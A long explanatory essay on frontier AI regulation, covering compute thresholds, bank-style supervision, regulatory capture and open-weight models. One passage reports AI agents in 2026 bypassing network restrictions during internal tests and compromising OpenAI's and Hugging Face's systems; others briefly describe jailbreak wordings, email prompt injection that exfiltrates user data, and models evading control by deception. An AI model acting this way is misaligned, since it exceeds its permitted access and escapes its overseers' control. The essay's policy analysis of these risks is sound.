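# Does frontier AI need its own regulation when only a few institutions can build it?

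## What frontier AI is, who can build it, and what the question is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems may have capabilities that threaten public safety. A frontier developer is an organisation that can train such a system itself. Few can, because most companies and universities lack the specialised chips, electricity, money and expertise required. People who work on AI policy disagree about what this means for the law. Some think a special statute is unnecessary for now because officials can deal with each developer directly. Others think having so few developers makes a statute easy to target and cheap to comply with.

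### What counts as frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave an influential early definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

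The word "could" matters because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and a developer may fail to notice them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted safety practices to apply before anyone had shown a particular model to be dangerous. In 2023 they did not think any deployed model had reached that point. They left out narrow systems, even harmful ones, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. One of their examples was a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules.

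The definition combines how a model compares with other models and how much harm it could do, and one can change without the other. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier, but it can do as much damage as before unless defences have improved. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for regulation. A statute needs a measurable substitute, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's annual spending.

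An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained network, and the software around it, which lets the model search the web, run code or work on a task for hours. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) pointed out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that capabilities and risks increasingly come from this software and from the computing power used to run the system, as well as from the model itself.

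### What training one takes

A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Qwen4-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion of them, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that the small technology site TecAdmin compiled from vendors' own pages. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs text from much of the internet through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers increasingly do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour successful attempts. Pretraining once took roughly 99 per cent of the computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 per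 cent, and that many expected it to rise.

Developers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. As a rough estimate using round hardware figures, one AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, to perform that many. Thirty thousand such chips working together would take about three months. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $900 million. They would draw 36 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes, assuming 1.2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking.

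Renting the chips costs less than buying them, but a developer still needs them all at once, in a data centre that can make them work as a single machine. The final training run is only part of the cost. Runs often fail midway and restart from an earlier point, some experimental techniques add nothing, and developers use more computing power to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

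Building frontier AI takes expertise as well as money. Developers keep many of their best methods secret, and few engineers know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run. Most of those engineers already work for the companies that train at this scale. Expertise is harder to measure than chips or megawatts, and it may take a newcomer the longest to acquire.

### Who the developers are

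Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in July 2025 that five to ten firms in the United States could produce frontier systems. They based the estimate on the cost of the work. Which firms count depends on how close to the lead a firm must be. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear on almost any list. Together, these four had released 44 major proprietary models in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the preceding six weeks, according to a tally in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, is a plausible fifth. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own large models, which would bring the count to seven.

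The estimate leaves out China. Alibaba released its newest flagship in the same fortnight as the American companies released theirs. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two smaller Chinese firms, publish the parameters of leading models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter these open-weight models. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) compared DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with the newest American models in late November, but it is an Arabic-language news report and not a strong source on technical standing.

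| Developer | Newest leading models, late 2026 | Release | Who can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Paying customers |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | All users |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Mainly organisations that pass a check |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon | 10 and 18 November | Paying customers |
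| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Paying customers; parameters unpublished |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash | Before late November | Anyone; open-weight |

These dates show who is active but give little evidence of who is ahead. TecAdmin warned that the scores published with such launches come from the vendors themselves. A model's place in the table also does not establish that it is dangerous.

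### Building, altering and using

More than a billion people use products that run on models only these few companies can make. Building these models takes an enormous investment, but using them is cheap. TecAdmin lists both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Demand is growing quickly. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to all OpenAI models rose 1.4-fold.

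Customers of this kind never get a copy of the model. It stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and the developer decides what it will do and for whom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research must apply to use it. Anthropic therefore decides who may use a capability it has already built, and it can change that decision later.

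Altering a model falls between building one and using one. It requires access to the parameters, or at least the developer's permission to adjust them, but costs far less than training from scratch. Cognition, an American software company, trained its coding model SWE-2.1 by reinforcement learning on top of an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, according to a headline in *Models & labs*, a news aggregator from AIAIAI.FYI. Someone with different aims could use similar methods to remove a model's safeguards. A rule that binds only the original developer works quite well for hosted models, which the developer still controls, but less well for open-weight models once they are published.

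### Why governments care now

Anderljung and colleagues wrote about severe dangers that AI might pose in the future. In 2026 developers and a government laboratory began to report test results that came close to those dangers, most clearly in hacking. OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities the company tests for and how it responds. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August the company said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI released Astra in September as its first model with the Critical rating, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI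 welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Outside evidence followed in December from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

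Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. A configuration error let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. The network was smaller than a real company's, and no security team was watching it, so the test did not show whether the models can avoid detection. Even so, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, thought the newest models could probably breach some British organisations unaided.

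Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models, reached a more limited verdict in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). AISI said that its results supported the Critical rating. Some of the difference probably comes from what each evaluator counts as "hardened". OpenAI wrote the definition, ran its own tests against it and chose the safeguards that followed, and no public authority has to agree to any step of that grading.

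Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's High level for self-improvement, meaning the capacity to help improve AI systems. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says the independent evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's internal models had roughly doubled the pace of the company's AI progress, though with many uncertainties. If this second-hand, provisional finding holds up, a regulator will have less time between model generations, and some of the most important capabilities will exist inside a company before any customer sees them.

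### The question, and four answers

Dedicated regulation means binding rules written for frontier developers or their models. It differs from general law, such as the law of negligence, fraud or computer intrusion, which applies to everyone, and from rules for all AI, which apply to firms of any size and usually govern a particular use, such as screening job applicants. California's SB 1047 was a proposal for dedicated regulation that would have required developers of the largest models to file safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or over $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, but the state has since passed a narrower law, so the current dispute is about both whether such rules should exist and how much they should demand.

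One answer is that a special law can wait. With so few developers, officials can talk to each of them and rely on researchers' professional ethics, company pledges and reports to government until binding rules exist. These stopgaps are called interim governance.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same number. They favour a law that covers only the large companies at the frontier, whatever models they build, and leaves out start-ups and ordinary users. They think its main task for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks.

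Other critics think the concentration itself is the problem. When a handful of companies control the technology and employ most of the people who understand it, they can gain power over their customers and over the officials meant to oversee them. These critics think special rules for those companies might entrench them.

The remaining answer is that the concentration will not last. Diario TI reported that the NCSC's Haigh expects open-weight models to match the cyber capability of the Astra models during 2027. A law aimed at today's developers would do little to restrain people who download those open-weight models. Those who take this view would rather regulate harmful uses and make society more resilient, for example by fixing flaws in exposed computer systems within hours instead of days.

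## How oversight changes when there are only a few developers

Most regulators oversee far more businesses than they can know individually. A food-safety agency, for example, writes general rules, inspects some kitchens and penalises those that break the rules. An agency responsible for five to ten frontier developers could work quite differently, which would make its job easier in some ways and harder in others.

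### What small numbers change

With so few firms, officials can get to know each one. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team like that learns how its bank measures risk, who really makes the decisions and which managers are slow to pass on bad news. The US government would need 105 to 140 people to give seven AI developers the same attention. At $500,000 each, a generous assumption for government staff, they would cost at most $70 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the $900 million cost of the chips for one large training run in the earlier example. Giving a thousand firms the same attention would take at least 15,000 people.

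Regulators can also tailor their review to each developer. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, so regulators might want its testing finished before release. They could let a developer that hosts its own model release it in stages and monitor how people use it. Either developer could present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. But if two firms face different demands, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the difference reflects risk or a friendly relationship with the regulator.

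The cost of compliance falls on companies that can afford it. In a summary of their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues inferred from the cost of training that their proposed rules would probably reach only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and put little or no burden on other developers. This is plausible for direct costs, since $10 million of testing and paperwork is 1 per cent of a $1 billion project. But the rules can also hurt others indirectly. Customers lose out when a useful model is delayed, and start-ups that build on open-weight models suffer if the rules discourage anyone from publishing them.

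Each firm's failure also matters more. When a food-safety agency closes a bad restaurant, people eat somewhere else. If a government suspended one of the few companies that supply frontier AI, thousands of businesses, and perhaps the government itself, would have to switch systems at once. The strongest penalty is therefore hard to use, and the companies know it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent in banking. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

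Regulators also learn less when there are only a few firms. Even with dozens of new models a year to study, officials would see only a handful of company cultures and, with luck, very few serious accidents. If only one company uses a particular safety practice and it has a good year, nobody can tell whether the practice or luck explains it.

Officials would also depend on the companies to explain what was happening, and the companies do not always know. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task over many steps) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until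 an audit in July. A government official working at OpenAI in May would have heard about the traffic, if at all, from staff who did not yet think it was important.

### The 2023 argument for frontier regulation

Anderljung and colleagues based their case for dedicated regulation on three problems with the technology, and the number of developers came in later.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" describes an "unexpected capabilities problem". Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as they add computing power, data and parameters. Specific abilities are less predictable and sometimes improve suddenly, as researchers had observed with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute that these jumps are real. It is harder to dispute that abilities can also appear after release. Users discovered that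 models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things that it could not do alone. A single round of tests at release can miss these abilities.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send the user's private data to the attacker. The same ability is often harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and the developer cannot see which setting the model is being used in.

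The proliferation problem is that many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to train one, so the risk depends heavily on who has access to it. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model. Within a week people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

Because of these problems, Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply during development, at release and afterwards. They proposed three building blocks:

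- A process for writing and updating safety standards, with academics, consumer representatives and AI researchers taking part.
- Ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Ways to make developers comply, ranging from voluntary certification to an authority that can fine them, and finally to licences.

A licence to release a model would work much like the approval a drug needs before sale. A licence to develop one would be more unusual, though the United States already requires a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the most dangerous activities and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that regulating too early could lock in bad rules and burden safety research.

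This oversight is practical because there are few developers. A government can audit seven companies thoroughly and require them to hold licences without creating a permit office for the whole software industry. Anderljung and colleagues listed the small number of developers as one of the assumptions their proposal partly relied on. They wrote that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. The proliferation problem they describe makes this assumption fragile. The rules have to work before a dangerous model gets out, because afterwards many more people would need to be restrained.

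### Supervision

The white paper left open how an enforcement authority would work day to day. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes his answer from banking. He uses "supervision" to mean a right to non-public information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, examine a new product before it goes on sale and require changes when they find a worrying pattern.

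For AI, the legislature would first prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work, its safety measures and its test results. Officials could ask for more, sit in on meetings and read documents about what a model can do. At first, they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

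Wills thinks this suits a technology whose gravest risks are still speculative, because the government can build expertise now and wait before imposing rigid rules. His model gives less support to the view that officials can manage without a special law by talking to each company. A bank takes its supervisor's questions seriously because a statute lets the supervisor demand answers and act on them. An official without those powers can ask the same questions, but the company decides how much to tell and whether to change anything.

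Wills does not recommend supervision for every industry. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions:

- No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
- The objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion.
- Supervision could in fact achieve it.

He concludes that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta should have supervisors, because no other form of regulation can both reduce the risks and leave room for innovation. Although the number of firms is not one of his conditions, it affects whether supervision could work, since an agency that cannot afford to watch its firms will achieve little. The hardest condition to satisfy is that no other form of regulation would work. People who prefer liability, or rules on how customers use AI, can fairly reply that it is too early to rule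 those out.

Bank supervision is also continuous. The largest American banks send in daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and officials meet regularly with managers and directors. Most of this work concerns how the bank manages its risks. Officials examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's account is misleading.

Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, although they may have been using it inside the company for some time. An inspector who comes once a year, or only at launch, could miss the most dangerous period. Continuous access would let officials learn about new capabilities before the public does and see how developers use AI in their own research.

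Regulators do not always need staff in a company's offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at the 54 American nuclear power plants because much of what can go wrong there is physical. One US banking regulator also keeps staff at the largest banks, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices. An AI supervisor could probably work mostly from its own offices too, because most evidence about an AI system is digital. The main exception is close study of a model's parameters, which would be safer on the company's premises than in a government copy that someone could steal.

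AI differs from nuclear power and banking because nobody has an accepted measure of how safe a model is. Nuclear regulators can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and bank supervisors have standard estimates of how much a bank could lose. The lack of such a measure for AI favours supervision over detailed rules, since officials cannot write a limit for something they cannot measure. But it also leaves a supervisor with little evidence for challenging a company's own experts when they say a model is safe.

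### A cost example

The choice between common rules and supervision depends on the number of firms, as a simple calculation illustrates. The figures are invented and could stand for millions of dollars a year. Let n be the number of firms, F the fixed cost of running the system, v the cost of checking and compliance for each firm, and L the loss per firm from requirements that do not fit it. The subscript R marks common rules and S marks supervision.

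Cost of common rules = F_R + n(v_R + L_R)

Cost of supervision = F_S + n(v_S + L_S)

Suppose common rules have a fixed cost of 60, because officials must research, write and keep updating requirements that suit every firm. Each firm adds only 2 to the cost. Supervision has a fixed cost of 20, because officials can start with general duties and work out the details firm by firm, but each firm adds 6, mostly for the staff who supervise it.

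| Number of firms | Common rules | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72 | 56 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 120 | 200 |

Common rules have a fixed cost of 60 and cost 2 per firm, while supervision has a fixed cost of 20 and costs 6 per firm. The totals are equal at ten firms, where the extra 40 in fixed cost matches the extra 4 per firm. Supervision is cheaper with fewer than ten firms, and common rules are cheaper with more. If the technology changed so fast that common rules fitted badly and cost more than 6 per firm, supervision would be cheaper for any number of firms.

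The model assumes that both systems prevent the same amount of harm, although even a small difference in the chance of a catastrophe could outweigh every figure in the table. It treats the number of firms as fixed, although strict requirements might discourage new ones from entering. It also treats each firm's risks as separate. Critics of bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis complained that officials had studied banks one at a time and neglected how trouble at one could spread to others. Finally, the model treats the two systems as alternatives, but a government can combine them, since supervisors can enforce common rules as well as use their own judgement.

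The comparison also leaves out regulatory capture, which can reverse the result. With six firms, supervision costs 16 less in total than common rules, or about 2.7 less per firm. If supervisors became so lenient that the public lost more than 2.7 per firm, common rules would be better even for so few firms, unless capture weakened those rules as well.

### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), use a stricter test: a policy must harm the public interest and must result from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying that leads to a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials thought up on their own. Companies have to take part in making policy because they have information officials need.

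George Stigler's classic 1971 theory says that established firms seek strict regulation to keep competitors out. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities and think tanks, excluding anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees instead feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. They described companies shaping which issues policymakers consider in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Most did not think that companies had already captured US policy. The sample was small and the researchers chose it partly for convenience, so the counts reflect these experts' concerns but don't measure how often industry influence succeeded.

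Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they want policymakers and the public to treat capture by large AI companies and governments as an emergency. They found that people most often justified capture by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, complaining of red tape or appealing to the national interest. They may disagree with the earlier interviewees partly because they define capture differently. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they count companies' violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law as a mechanism of capture. Under the test that Wei and colleagues use, breaking the law counts as capture only if the company's influence also changes policy.

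Supervision is more vulnerable to capture than published rules. Supervisors decide what to investigate and how hard to press, and they do much of this in private because firms share sensitive information more readily in confidence. Some may go easy on a company that could later hire them. Others may adopt the views of the company's staff after years of working with clever people who believe in their work. Wills accepts that supervisors can become too deferential, particularly where companies pay much higher salaries, but he does not think this defeats his case.

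Aviation shows how oversight can weaken without bribes or job offers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf, as it did with Boeing's employees for the 737 MAX. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to show what happens when a regulator lets a manufacturer check its own work.

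Delegation alone does not explain the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A bad design caused them, and the FAA had delegated some of its checking to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. But delegation meant that many of the people checking the design were paid by the company that wanted to sell it. Boeing is also the only American maker of large airliners, so the FAA had no second domestic manufacturer whose engineers might have told it what to look for. An AI regulator would have several developers to compare, but it would have far less engineering knowledge of its own than the FAA and no comparable body of tested standards, so it would be more tempted to let the companies do the checking.

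### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, would object even to an honest and expert regulator. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), his detailed reply to the white paper, starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. Howard argues that a regulator that insists on safe models will therefore end up allowing the public only a restricted service, while people inside a few companies keep the unrestricted model. If AI becomes very powerful, those people will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to control them. He expects rivals to try to steal the models or train their own, and ambitious people to try to get onto the licensing board, which could become one of the most powerful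 bodies in the world.

Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI rather than its development. People would be liable for the harm they did with AI, and anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass safety checks first. He also favoured powerful open models, so that independent experts could use the best available tools to look for threats.

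Events since 2023 have weakened parts of this argument. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which any large company could afford. Costs have since risen several times over, and a few companies have come to dominate the frontier in the United States without a licensing law. Such a law could still make their position more secure.

Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does harm only when someone uses it. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems during internal testing, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that testing an agent is a kind of use, but then a law on use would have to govern what developers do inside their own laboratories, which is much of what the white paper proposed. Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, who helped write the white paper, gave a more modest defence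 in the online magazine Lawfare in 2024. They agreed that rules on use could address many of the problems and that many harmful uses were already illegal, but thought that governments would sometimes have to intervene earlier.

Howard's point about unequal access has held up better. Anthropic keeps Mythos, the less restricted version of its newest model, mainly for organisations it has approved. The company has good reasons for this, but it is close to the arrangement he predicted, and a legal duty to restrict dangerous capabilities would entrench it.

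Anderljung and colleagues admitted that a narrow political group or an authoritarian government could abuse control over frontier AI. That danger exists even without a statute, because officials can pressure companies informally. A law can at least set out what officials may demand and let companies challenge those demands in court.

### Safeguards

Banking and nuclear power have a fairly standard set of defences against regulatory capture. Regulators can move supervisors between firms at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a firm they supervised, and have other agencies review their work. They can also examine how every firm handles one issue, so an unusually lenient judgement stands out.

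Comparison across firms should work well with only a few developers, because one team can study all of them. The rules on staff will be harder to apply. Rotation loses some of the detailed knowledge that made supervision attractive, and there are few developers to rotate staff between. A long waiting period deters recruits when most jobs in their specialism are at the firms they would supervise. Wills notes that agencies can offer experts public service and real authority in place of an industry salary. That will attract some people, but probably fewer than an agency would like.

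Other proposals address who pays the overseer and what happens when the overseer objects. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, citing bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank does not pay its supervisor at its own discretion, and that the supervisor has known steps for escalating a concern, ending in the power to act. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund run by an independent body and letting them stop a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Developers could accept all this by contract, though Rosenbacke and colleagues think it would need legislation to last. The fund would remove the most direct financial pressure on evaluators, but it would not help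 those who lacked the expertise to know when to intervene. The Credit Suisse case suggests that even an expert regulator may not use its strongest power in time.

Another option is to have more than one body check each developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines government examination with independent verifiers, private bodies that check whether developers meet their obligations. Developers would choose a verifier from an accredited list but would also have to undergo government-assigned audits. A verifier that was lenient with its client would risk another auditor finding what it missed. This protects against a weak verifier, but the government, which accredits the verifiers and assigns the audits, could itself be captured.

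Openness helps guard against regulatory capture. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a summary of research by Birhane and colleagues, recommends borrowing tactics that campaigners have used against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules for contacts between government and companies. Wei and colleagues also want more technical expertise in government and civil society, and non-industry funding for AI research and policy work. These measures give outsiders a better chance of noticing capture. Supervision limits how far openness can go, because companies would share less with officials if they expected the information to become public.

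Preventing entrenchment requires different safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments subsidise compliance for smaller developers and step in against abuses of market power, and a statute could exempt small firms altogether. A post from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports some form of licensing, combined with competition rules and liability for developers. These measures would make it easier for a new company to reach the frontier. They would do less to address Howard's deeper complaint, because almost everyone else would still have restricted access even if there were an eighth or ninth developer. A supervisor could require developers to let outside researchers study the unrestricted models. This would reduce the imbalance somewhat, but each additional person with access is another way a model could leak.

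## Deciding which developers a law covers, and for how long

A company has to know whether a law applies to it before it can comply, so legislators choose something they can measure and set a threshold at which duties begin. For frontier AI, the measure and threshold they choose determine which developers have to comply at first and how quickly the law goes out of date.

Toner and Fist ran workshops on the problem in 2023 and distinguished two ways to define "frontier" in law, by closeness to the leading edge or by level of risk. A law based on the leading edge drops models as newer ones overtake them, while a law based on risk keeps adding models to its list. Toner and Fist thought the leading edge was more workable, because they mainly wanted regulation to help the government understand what the newest systems can do. Someone worried about weapons might prefer a definition based on risk.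 Most statutes and bills use a fixed numerical threshold, which starts near the leading edge. As the edge advances, the law gradually comes to cover older models too, though no one decided that it should.

### Four kinds of threshold

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorted the possible thresholds into four kinds:

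- Developer thresholds use a fact about the company, such as its revenue or number of employees. American workplace-safety rules, for example, excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records.
- Cost thresholds use what went into a model, such as money, data, energy or computing power.
- Model thresholds use what the model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws. The American limit on lead in children's products works similarly, because a laboratory has to test the product itself.
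- Impact thresholds use what happens after release. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

They advised legislators to start from the purpose of the law. Revenue is a sensible criterion for a law meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit a law meant to prevent the misuse of hacking abilities. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it gets test results only after training and user numbers later still. A company that learns only after release that a law applies to it can't go back and protect the training run from theft.

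Outsiders also need a way to check which companies the law covers. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a warning that such a rule may achieve little.

### Counting computing power

Most AI thresholds so far have used the number of operations in training, known as training compute. A common estimate for a language model's pretraining is:

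C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just over the 10²⁶ threshold common in American laws and bills. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs 4.8 × 10²⁵, which is less than half the American threshold but almost five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

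The estimate needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Two models with the same advertised size can therefore be on opposite sides of the American threshold.

It also leaves out post-training. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining, which is below the American threshold. If post-training makes up 10 per cent of all operations, the total is exactly 10²⁶, and at 20 per cent it is about 1.13 × 10²⁶. The law then covers the developer only if it counts post-training.

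Compute is still attractive to legislators. Bommasani and colleagues note that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers know the figure early, and that whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically. But different types of model, such as those for text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and compute doesn't measure how many people will use a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that legislators should not rely only on a cost threshold such as training compute, and thought it might work best as an easy first filter, followed by a closer look at the developers it catches.

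Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also weigh other factors, such as test results, energy use and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below that threshold.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the EU AI Act's numerical threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's wording implies, because the EU's AI Office has too few staff to examine every general-purpose model. He also noted that the Act regulates models and not the systems and agents built around them.

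### The case against model triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should not depend on any property of a model. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly treated its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a rough proxy, and no research had found that danger begins at that number. They wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which many people expected to be much larger.

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, both trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. O1-mini could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They cite a Microsoft paper that gives o1-mini 100 billion parameters, a figure that may be wrong. With that many parameters and a guess of 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an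 eighth of the bill's threshold.

Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to work out an answer. The extra computing happens when someone uses the model, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't count it. Many small models working on parts of a task at once can also be powerful, although each is far below the threshold.

Deciding what counts as training is also becoming harder. Legislators have to settle whether to include failed runs and the production of artificial data. Future models may keep learning after release, in which case almost all their use might count. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a harder case, in which a developer uses a covered model to discover a better design, then trains a small but powerful model with it. Legislators would have to decide whether the first model's training counts as part of the second's.

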